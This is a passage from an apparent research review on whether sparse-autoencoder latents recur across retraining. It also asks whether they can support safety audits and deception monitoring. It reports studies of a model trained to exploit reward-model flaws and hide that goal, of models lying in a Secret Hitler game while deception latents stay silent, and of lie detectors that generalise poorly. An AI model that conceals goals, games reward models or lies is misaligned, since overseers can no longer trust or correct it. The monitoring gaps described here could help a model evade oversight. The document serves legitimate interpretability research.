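Seed studies of other models offer only a rough guide. With 64 active latents per token and 136 billion training tokens, the average latent in OpenAI's dictionary fired about four million times during training, almost the same as in the GPT-2 experiment where Gerasimov and colleagues found half of the latents were stable. But OpenAI's dictionary was 128 times as large, and larger dictionaries tend to be less repeatable. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues describe many of their ten latents as responding to whole passages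 rather than particular words. Such latents probably fire more often than average, which should make them more repeatable.

Dictionaries are likely to differ in their sarcasm latents. Of the ten latents, the four with the most similar directions all concerned kinds of sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and satirical descriptions of what not to do. A smaller dictionary might have combined these four into one latent, and a retrained one might have divided them differently. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also contain villain and sarcasm latents that grow stronger after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The general account therefore probably applies beyond GPT-4o, but nobody can track an individual latent between models whose activations have different meanings.

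### An audit for a hidden goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a goal that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by imitating human judgements. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

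Four teams who knew nothing about this training investigated the model:

| Team | SAEs | Training data | Hours worked | Researcher-hours | Found the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | 11 | 31 | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | 6 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | no | no | over 14 | over 70 | no |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents active at the final full stop. After inspecting almost 200, the researcher found one for reward-model bias. The texts that activated it included the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 documents in the pretraining data. Once the latent had led the researcher to these documents, the rest of the audit was easy.

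A semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, would have worked too. When Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search used a separate small model and no information from inside the model under audit. Team 1's success is therefore weak evidence that the latent revealed anything about the model's goal.

Other inputs gave better evidence. Latents for reward-model bias also fired when the model put chocolate in a recipe, a case where semantic search usually failed. One of these latents was active on 96% of the formatting tokens that open the assistant's reply to an ordinary question, and another on 91%. This suggests that the model linked reward-model bias with its own role as assistant, and not only with texts about AI. Steering was harder to interpret because amplifying these latents made the biased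 behaviour less likely for some of the flaws, and Marks and colleagues didn't know why. In a brief test, steering with latents related to honesty didn't help the audit.

#### More than one dictionary

This audit comes closest to replicating a goal feature, because latents for reward-model bias appeared in more than one dictionary. During the game, the teams used SAEs of several sizes and crosscoders, a related design, all trained on a mixture of 96.6% pretraining text and 3.4% chat-formatted text. Marks and colleagues later found that SAEs trained only on the pretraining text had better features for reward-model bias, and they used one with 1 million latents for their follow-up experiments.

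Marks and colleagues compared the quality of the features. Two dictionaries can each have a good latent for reward-model bias even if the latents point in different directions or fire on different texts. Removing just 3.4% of the training data also made a noticeable difference. Marks and colleagues suggest that chat text causes latents for different aspects of the assistant to merge into one. If they are right, a goal feature can depend on a small detail of the SAE's training that most users of the dictionary wouldn't think to check.

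Using latents as a search tool, as Anthropic did when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A researcher who reads a flagged transcript can discover that the latent fired for a bad reason. But nobody reads the transcripts that no latent flagged, so researchers wouldn't notice if a relevant latent were missing from the dictionary.

### Deception latents that stay silent

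DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception latents on models' own lies rather than on texts about lying. They adapted the board game *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. Each model received an invented transcript in which it was the hidden leader of the fascist team and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once, though some were tested only twice.

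In a Gemma Scope dictionary, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 latents with labels related to deception. The model continued to lie whether they turned the latents up or down. The same method did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering worked.

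Bananas are an easier target because a model can leave out a topic without changing its plans. The game also makes lying the obvious way to win, and a latent that represents betrayal in novels may not affect the decision to lie. These results are preliminary and come from small samples, but they are evidence against a monitor that relies on the word "deception" in a latent's label, because it would have missed most of these lies.

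DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with latents as a group. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading, and the overall pattern of latent activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. The most informative latents for the 8B model included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places a trade is likely to contain such text, so these latents may have detected the trade rather than any dishonesty about it.

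### Do latents detect lies better than raw activations?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, avoided the problem of labels by training classifiers on all 131,072 latents of one public SAE for Gemma-2-27B at once. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on the model's activations. The training examples contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the tests contained other kinds of lies.

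The table gives the results for logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. Each score is the probability that the classifier rates a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. The ceiling comes from a new classifier trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Its input was the model's activations after a follow-up question asking whether the answer had been deceptive.

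| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE latents | Ceiling with activations | Ceiling with latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, under instructions to persuade | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

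Latents gave no clear advantage. The ceilings were almost equal, so the SAE preserved most of the information useful for detecting these lies. The difficulty was that a classifier trained on some kinds of lies didn't recognise others. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test the small differences for statistical significance, and they used only one SAE.

A second experiment, without an SAE, makes it doubtful that one latent could represent deception in general. The same type of classifier scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's denials of hazardous knowledge. It usually rated the lie as more honest than the truthful answer. If the model represents a simple fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge so differently, no choice of seed or dictionary size will produce a single direction that detects both.

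### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce the main results from Claude 3 Sonnet with open tools. It used 32 public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each layer, with about 32,000 latents each, and reproduced the basic results. In layer 18, for example, a coffee latent fired on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and amplifying it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee.

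However, steering worked best in the middle layers, often produced chaotic text in early ones and had little effect in late ones. The steering strength used also varied widely, from 2 for the coffee latent to 15 for one that responded to "would have". A researcher who tried only one layer and strength could easily miss a latent's effect.

In layer 29, another latent was labeled "references to coffee" but fired on words that begin with "coff", including "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Someone comparing the two layers by label would have concluded that the coffee feature persisted, although one latent represented a drink and the other a string of letters. Comparing two seeds by label could lead to the same mistake.

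Another mislabelled latent could interest a safety researcher. Its label was "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fired strongly on a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and didn't estimate how common such errors are.

### A wrong label, an unstable latent or a spread-out concept

When a "deception" latent fails to fire on a lie, its label may be wrong, the model may represent deception through many latents at once, or the SAE may have missed a better latent by chance. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest the first two explanations for their results. They didn't test the role of chance, which would have required retraining the SAEs.

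Testing a latent on more varied texts can expose a wrong label without any retraining. For deception, these texts should include lies by the model itself as well as stories and news about lying. Steering at several strengths, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did, is another check. Retraining is a poor way to detect wrong labels. For example, a latent for words that begin with "coff" might return under every seed and be labeled "coffee" each time.

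Instability across training runs can't by itself explain why a latent doesn't fire in the dictionary where it was found, but another run might have produced a better latent. Testing this requires training several SAEs. Suppose that 20% of SAEs with a given configuration contain a latent that fires reliably when the model lies. A study with one SAE would then miss it 80% of the time. With ten SAEs, the chance that all of them lack it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Negative results from a single dictionary are therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

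#### Many weak latents

A concept that is spread over many latents can be easy to detect from the whole group and almost invisible in each member. Suppose that lies raise the activity of 25 latents, each by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the latents vary independently with a normal distribution. If $d$ is the difference between lies and honest answers in standard deviations, the probability of ranking a lie above an honest answer is

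$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one latent, $d$ is 0.3 and $P$ is only 0.58. Adding up all 25 multiplies $d$ by $\sqrt{25}$, which gives 1.5, and raises $P$ to 0.86.

Steering has the same problem. If the 25 decoder directions are at right angles to each other and contribute equally to the overall direction for lying, each has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it. Removing one shortens the overall direction by about 2%, which is unlikely to change the model's behaviour.

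Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an example, unrelated to deception, of latents that work together. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppressing any one of three latents had little effect on the model's ability to write recipes or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three filled the instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did so in only 6 of 2,400, so the larger intervention alone doesn't explain the damage. A test that adjusts deception latents one at a time could miss a joint effect like this.

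However, spreading alone can't explain the poor results in the lie-detection study, because those classifiers could combine as many latents as they needed and still failed on new kinds of lies. The better explanation is that different lies have less in common inside the model than the word "deception" implies. We can't yet tell which explanation applies to the silent latents in the *Secret Hitler* game.

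### The best evidence for these features

GPT-4o's toxic persona latent has the strongest support. Its label fits both web text and chat data, and steering changes the model's behaviour in both directions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the latent also separated every aligned model from every misaligned one. They found further evidence outside the SAE, in the written reasoning of another model, o3-mini, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" after they trained it to give bad answers.

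If steering GPT-4o with a direction makes it behave like a villain, that result holds even if no retrained SAE includes the direction. Retraining matters more for the claim that "toxic persona" is one of the units in which the model represents character, because a second SAE might have two latents that each control part of the behaviour, or a broader one that controls more of it.

That claim would be stronger if other methods found the same directions, but there is little such agreement outside refusal. Templeton and colleagues made simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find some of their latents, subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most, and most didn't steer the model as expected. This favors SAE latents as practical tools when examples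 are scarce, but it also means the probes didn't independently confirm the latents.

The blind audit adds a different kind of support because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. Two teams found the hidden goal using SAEs, but another team found it without them, and faster than one of the two. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help such audits, but that more blind trials are needed to establish whether it does in practice.

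### Which results have other dictionaries confirmed?

The table lists the dictionaries behind each result and what the researchers varied.

| Study | Model | SAEs | What varied | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | three sizes, each safety latent shown from one | steering strength | top texts and steering |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | one | fine-tuning data and seed | steering in both directions, separation of models |
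| Marks and colleagues | version of Claude 3.5 Haiku | several | SAE size and training data, with features compared by quality | blind audit |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Llama models | public SAEs for different models | language model and game | most deception latents silent, steering failed |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B | one | kind of lie and classifier | no clear gain over activations |
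| Ronge and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32, one per layer | layer and steering strength | basic results reproduced, some labels wrong |

No published study appears to retrain an SAE with new seeds or sizes and follow a deception, persona or goal latent from one dictionary to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues have the right method, but they report results for whole dictionaries. The hidden-objective audit used several dictionaries and a suitable feature, but for a different purpose. So we have no measured reappearance probability for any feature in this section.

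The materials for such a study already exist. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a model and its training data. The model exploits flaws in reward models and conceals this goal. Because the goal is known, researchers could check whether each retrained SAE has a latent that responds both to descriptions of the flaws and to the model's exploitation of them. If they retrained 20 SAEs and all had such a latent, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86% of SAEs with that configuration would have one.

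They could then compare the latents' directions and the texts that activate them. Finding a suitable latent in every dictionary would be enough for an auditor who wants a search tool. But if the latents' directions differed substantially, the auditor would have no grounds for treating any one of them as the model's own representation of its goal.

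## Training methods that make features more repeatable

Starting two training runs from the same weights and using the same data in the same order would produce identical dictionaries, but we would learn nothing about the language model from their agreement. Researchers have proposed several less trivial methods, each of which also tests a possible cause of instability. For each method, we need to know whether it makes the latents more accurate or only more alike.

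None of these experiments tracks a safety-relevant feature from one SAE to another. The largest language model they used was Llama 3.1 8B, and most used much smaller models.

### Anchoring directions to the data

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's direction can point anywhere, even where no activation ever lies. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limited this freedom by building each direction out of real activations. They first used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to summarise an image model's activations as 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$. Each decoder direction is then

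$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + r_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \|r_i\| \le \delta$$

which is a weighted average of the centres plus a small correction $r_i$. Training adjusts the weights and corrections but not the centres.

On the image model DINOv2, the mean cosine between matched latents from different seeds was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE. Explained variance was about 89% for both. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every decoder direction starts as one of the cluster centres, which were the same in every run, so the decoders were identical before training began. This weakens the evidence that unanchored directions cause instability.

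They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions to separate the effect of the shared start from that of the constraint. The table shows their distances converted to mean cosines between matched latents.

| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2: cosine | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
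| Archetypal | shared centres | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK | shared centres | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE had higher agreement and better reconstruction than the archetypal one. In a further experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung also gave the archetypal SAEs random starts. After 50 million tokens, the mean best-match cosine similarity between seeds was about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint seems to have slowed convergence. These runs were short and used one set of training choices, and longer runs might change the ranking. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstructions when they tried archetypal SAEs on text.

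Cosines can also be misleadingly high when directions stay close to the data. Language-model activations often share a large average component, so any two point in partly similar directions. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, but it fell to almost zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation first.

Archetypal SAEs also beat TopK SAEs on a test that doesn't depend on agreement between seeds. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with one latent per object. In archetypal SAEs, the best latent for each object predicted its presence with about 95% accuracy, compared with 82% in TopK SAEs. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so 82% is a poor score. K-means alone scored 77%, so the cluster centres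 themselves don't explain the archetypal SAEs' success, but starting training from them might. Nobody has run this test on an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the same centres.

### Constraining the weights

Jedryszek and Crook tried a more familiar method, adding the sum of the squared weights to the SAE's loss. Penalising large weights often favours simpler solutions when a problem has many nearly equivalent ones. Because they kept the decoder vectors at length 1, the penalty affected only the encoder.

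On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that passed the strict matching rule in other seeds from under 2% to about 35%, and the share with a decoder match from under 10% to about 50%. But it also drove most latents to zero. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 remained live.

The number of matched latents rose proportionally less than the percentage, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). By the looser decoder measure, the number may have fallen, since 50% of 1,699 is about 850. Small dictionaries also tend to be more repeatable without any penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they left that comparison for later work.

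The penalty also appeared to make steering more effective. The test steered with randomly chosen live latents, and GPT-5.1 judged whether each output had become more related to the latent's explanation. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. But the test left out 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 latents because they had no valid explanation, while all 300 from the ordinary SAE had one. If we count the missing latents as failures, the penalised SAE's rate falls to 72 out of 900, or 8%, which is only slightly above 6.3%. The penalty might still help someone who already has a well-explained latent, but someone searching for a rare hidden goal might lose the relevant latent altogether.

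Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, proposed a constraint that keeps more latents alive. It requires each latent's encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$ to satisfy

$$e_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

If an activation is $t d_i$, the latent's own decoder direction at strength $t$, the encoder then returns exactly $t$, apart from the bias, because $e_i \cdot (t d_i) = t$. In ordinary SAEs, $e_i \cdot d_i$ is close to zero for many latents, so they barely respond to their own decoder directions.

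On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents, aligned TopK SAEs trained from different seeds were more similar to each other throughout training than ordinary TopK SAEs were. Aligned training also improved reconstruction and left almost no dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain in stability to removing the freedom to choose the encoder and decoder separately. Fewer dead latents could also explain part of the gain, since dead latents lower the average similarity. Comparing only live latents would help separate the two explanations.

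Mutual feature regularisation, an earlier method that Jedryszek and Crook describe, trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar features. Because agreement among those SAEs is a training target, it isn't independent evidence that the features are real. Testing whether they are would require a second group of SAEs, trained independently of the first.

### Putting the latents in order

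Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extended the Matryoshka idea of nested dictionaries. Instead of a few nested sizes, their ordered SAE uses every size from one latent to all $m$:

$$\mathcal L(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p_\ell\, \|x - \hat x_\ell\|_2^2$$

where $\hat x_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents and $p_\ell$ is the weight on that size. The first latents have to be useful by themselves, so the most important features should come first in every run.

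A fixed order would let researchers compare latents by index, but it can't by itself raise a one-to-one matching score, because that matching ignores order. The score rises only if the ordered loss also changes the latents' directions.

In a test with 100 known features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs raised the mean cosine between learned and true features to 0.81, from 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Agreement between seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66. This evidence is useful because recovery of the true features improved even more than agreement. In a second artificial dataset, however, the ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the other designs and reconstructed the data less well.

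The paper also presents a theorem that minimizing the loss always recovers the true features in order of frequency if the spark condition holds. A small example contradicts it. Suppose two equally common features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each activation contains one of them at strength 1, and only one latent may fire at a time. The dictionary has two latents, and the loss gives equal weight to the first latent alone and to both together.

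With the true dictionary, the first latent reconstructs half of the activations and leaves an error of 1 on the others. The average error is 0.5 with the first latent alone and 0 with both, so the loss is 0.25. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features and fires for both, the error on every activation is $(1-0.9)/2 = 0.05$, and the loss is also 0.05. Two seeds could therefore learn the same blend, even though it matches neither feature exactly. The artificial features in the successful test pointed in random directions, which rarely overlap this much, but related concepts in a language model might.

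Ordered SAEs gave mixed results on language models. With 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B, their early latents were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their overall agreement was lower. Their advantage over a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen sizes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M, the advantage disappeared after about the first 128 latents, and a Matryoshka SAE with fixed sizes was more repeatable than the ordered SAE. A latent for a rare kind of deception would probably come late in the order, where the method helps least.

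### Combining several dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues used the results of many training runs without changing the training objective. They took latents from several TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and added each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a latent already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared across the runs, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most repeatable ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

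The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the least repeatable latents did worse than a new SAE with random starting weights and the same brief training. The pooled dictionary's scores on standard tests were similar to those of an ordinary one:

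| Test | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disabling one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Stability and good reconstruction are therefore compatible, at least with several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't show that a single run could achieve both. Choosing latents because they recur also guarantees some of the improvement in stability. The test scores are better evidence that the chosen latents are useful, but they don't show that these are the variables GPT-2 itself uses.

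The selection could also discard the latents a safety researcher most wants to find. In one pool, every selected latent had a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, so a real deception latent that appeared in only 20% of runs would have been excluded. An auditor should therefore search the rejected latents too.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Gadgil and colleagues to combine SAEs with different starting weights into an ensemble that keeps all their latents. The ensemble can either join the separate dictionaries or use boosting, in which each new SAE is trained on the errors of the earlier ones. If a latent reappears in 20% of runs, a joined dictionary from eight new runs has an 83% chance of containing a match. Ensembles would therefore agree much better than single SAEs even if no individual run became more stable. This wider coverage helps an auditor who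 wants to avoid missing a feature. But the joined dictionary is eight times as large and contains many near-copies, so its higher agreement isn't evidence that any particular latent is one of the model's own units.

### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable because they learn accidental features from training text unlike anything the language model handles well. To avoid such text, they had each model generate its own, starting from only the beginning-of-text token. They then trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each dataset and counted one-to-one decoder matches.

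In Pythia-2.8B, which has had no instruction training, sparse autoencoders shared more of their features across seeds when trained on the model's own text (29%) than when trained on three datasets of instructions and answers (13% to 22%). Text from the smaller Pythia-1.4B gave 23%, so the text apparently had to suit the particular model. In Pythia-1.4B, however, self-generated text had almost no advantage over two of the three instruction datasets (71.5% against 71.3% and 71.4%).

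The advantage disappeared against ordinary text collections:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Each entry has only two seeds, so many of these differences could be chance, but the model's own text never gave the most repeatable features. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models know, and that their generated text may have been too narrow. Unfamiliar text may therefore add to instability, but it can't be the main cause. The low figures for Llama 3.1 8B may be partly because those SAEs were trained on only 150 million tokens.

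In this experiment, SAEs trained on the model's own text generally shared fewer features across seeds, but they gave the best results in 12 of 18 comparisons in which a simple classifier had to sort texts by topic, sentiment or grammar. Training on this text also carries a risk for safety work. A model that generates text without a prompt may rarely produce the situations in which it would deceive someone, so an SAE trained on that text might not learn a latent for them.

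### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues asked whether researchers could identify the stable latents without retraining at all. They computed six statistics for each latent in a TopK SAE for Pythia-70M:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires when it does
- how crowded its neighbourhood in the dictionary is
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder vector
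- its encoder bias

They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish stable latents (matched in both other seeds) from unstable ones (matched in neither). Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, was 0.87. Firing frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, and guessing would give 0.5.

Crowding was the best single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They had thought that every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts, to which every run devotes many latents. Another is that a match within 46 degrees is easy to find in a crowded region, but their check that matched latents fire on the same tokens counts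 against this.

Crowding accounts for only part of the predictor's performance. Removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.032, and removing firing strength lowered it by 0.037. The finding also doesn't give researchers a reason to train SAEs with more crowded dictionaries, because whatever makes a feature repeatable may also cause the crowding.

The predictor carried over well to larger models of the same family. The table compares it with a new predictor trained on each model's own stability data:

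| Model | Predictor from Pythia-70M | Model's own predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

For these results, Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to each new model's own averages and spreads, which requires no retraining. Without this step, the AUROC on GPT-2 fell to 0.41, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. A predictor trained on SAEs after 50 million tokens reached an AUROC of only about 0.70 at most on the same SAEs after a billion tokens. With 256 active latents, where few latents are stable, even a predictor trained for that setting reached only 0.71.

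An AUROC of 0.87 is useful for sorting thousands of latents but leaves a lot of doubt about any single latent. Suppose the predictor's scores for stable and unstable latents follow normal distributions of equal width, and the cutoff is halfway between their means. The predictor would then classify about 79% of each group correctly. If 76% of latents are stable, as in the main experiment, about 92% of the latents labeled stable would be stable, but only 54% of those labeled unstable would be unstable.

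Brzozowski and Chung offer another indicator that needs only one training run, the product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, this product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely each latent matched one in a larger dictionary. It therefore helps predict whether a latent persists when the dictionary grows, but it accounts for only 42% of the variation in how closely latents matched.

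Both indicators come from small models, and the six-statistic predictor leaves out two groups of latents that matter for safety work. The first group has a match in only one of the two other seeds, which makes these latents the hardest to classify. The second group fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, and could easily include a latent for a rare form of deception. A researcher would still have to retrain the SAE to find out whether such a latent is stable.

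## What agreement between autoencoders can and cannot prove

If the latent labelled "deception" reappears when an SAE is retrained with a new seed, a researcher might infer that it reflects something in the language model, since an accident of the first run would be unlikely to happen twice. Scientists in many fields reason this way, and philosophers of science have worked out when such inferences hold and how they fail.

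### The argument from robustness

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) calls a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. We believe a table is really there partly because sight and touch put its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Adding independent derivations can make a result much more reliable. If each of $m$ independent derivations has a probability $p$ of failing, they all fail with probability $p^m$, which is 0.008 for three derivations with $p = 0.2$.

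This calculation breaks down if the derivations share a fault. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Then M. J. Wade ran an experiment with flour beetles and found that it could be a strong force. Wade then re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. The models agreed because they shared these assumptions, and Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement pseudorobustness.

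*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes a similar mistake in biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers saw what looked like a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, under both electron and light microscopes. Others purified it and tried to work out its function. Most scientists now think that mesosomes were artifacts of sample preparation. Using different microscopes did not expose the error, because the samples had all passed through the same "inferential bottleneck" when they were prepared.

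A conclusion can be right even when all the evidence for it shares a bottleneck. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that transferred traits between bacteria. Critics fairly pointed out that all six relied on the same purification method, which might have left up to 5% protein in the sample, but the conclusion was right.

### How independent are two SAEs?

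Two SAEs that differ only in their seed are trained on the same activations, with the same loss and architecture, and the same language model usually writes their labels. If a latent appears in both, it probably wasn't an accident of the starting weights. But the data or the loss could produce the same mistake from any starting weights.

We already know of two artefacts that could appear in every dictionary, because every run uses the same loss. The loss favours a single latent for "blue square" over separate latents for the colour and the shape. It also favours a "lying" latent that doesn't fire where a narrower latent already covers the case. A labelling model could also repeat its mistakes across dictionaries, for example by calling every latent for words that begin with "coff" a coffee latent.

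Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption does little harm if it is well established. SAE studies all assume that the software recorded the activations correctly, which nobody doubts, but they also assume that concepts correspond to directions, which is much less certain.

Changing one assumption also tests only that assumption. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that a result from scientific models can survive a change in one assumption and still be false because of another that all the models share. The table applies this to SAEs.

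| What the researcher changes | What agreement helps to rule out | What could still cause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | an accident of the starting weights | anything the data, loss or design favours |
| Training text and its order | a quirk of one collection of text | compounds and absorption |
| Dictionary size | a unit that appears at only one size | a bias common to all sparse dictionaries |
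| SAE design | an effect of one sparsity rule | the assumption that concepts are directions |
| Method, such as a linear probe | an effect of SAE training | misleading differences between the test prompts |

*Effects and Artifacts* argues that robustness analysis can separate natural phenomena from artifacts but can't separate experimentally produced effects from artifacts. This is a problem for SAE latents, because researchers produce them by training. The paper proposes comparing how an effect changes with the method used to produce it. For a deception latent, this would mean recording which changes in training make it appear, split or disappear. Finding that the latent appears only when the training text includes chatbot conversations, for example, would be more informative than another successful match.

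### A worked example

Suppose we give a 30% probability to the claim that a latent tracks a real variable, meaning something that the language model itself uses in its computations. If it does, the latent has an 80% chance of recurring under a new seed. If it doesn't, the latent is an artifact with a 10% chance of recurring. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. If the latent recurs, Bayes' rule gives

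$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{recurs}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.1}=\frac{0.24}{0.31}\approx 0.77$$

If the two SAEs share a bias that makes artifacts recur 60% of the time, the same result raises the probability only to 0.24/0.66, or about 36%.

| | Artifacts recur 10% of the time | Artifacts recur 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30% | 30% |
| The latent recurs | 77% | 36% |
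| The latent doesn't recur | 9% | 18% |

The shared bias weakens the evidence in both directions. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a result is if the latent is real than if it isn't. A successful match has a ratio of 8 without the shared bias and only 1.33 with it.

#### Why more seeds may not help

If each new seed had a likelihood ratio of 8, three matches would multiply the odds by 512 and raise the probability from 30% to 99.5%. Stegenga and Menon show that we can multiply these ratios if the results are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Following an objection by the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, they note that the second condition often fails. If the hypothesis is false, any of many alternatives could be true. The first positive result makes some of these more likely, which makes the next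 positive result more likely.

Artifacts in SAEs could easily work like this. Suppose that 30% of latents are real, 20% are artifacts of the loss that recur just as often as real ones, and 50% are accidents that recur 10% of the time. After $n$ matches in $n$ new seeds, the probability that the latent is real is

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8^n}{0.3\times 0.8^n+0.2\times 0.8^n+0.5\times 0.1^n}$$

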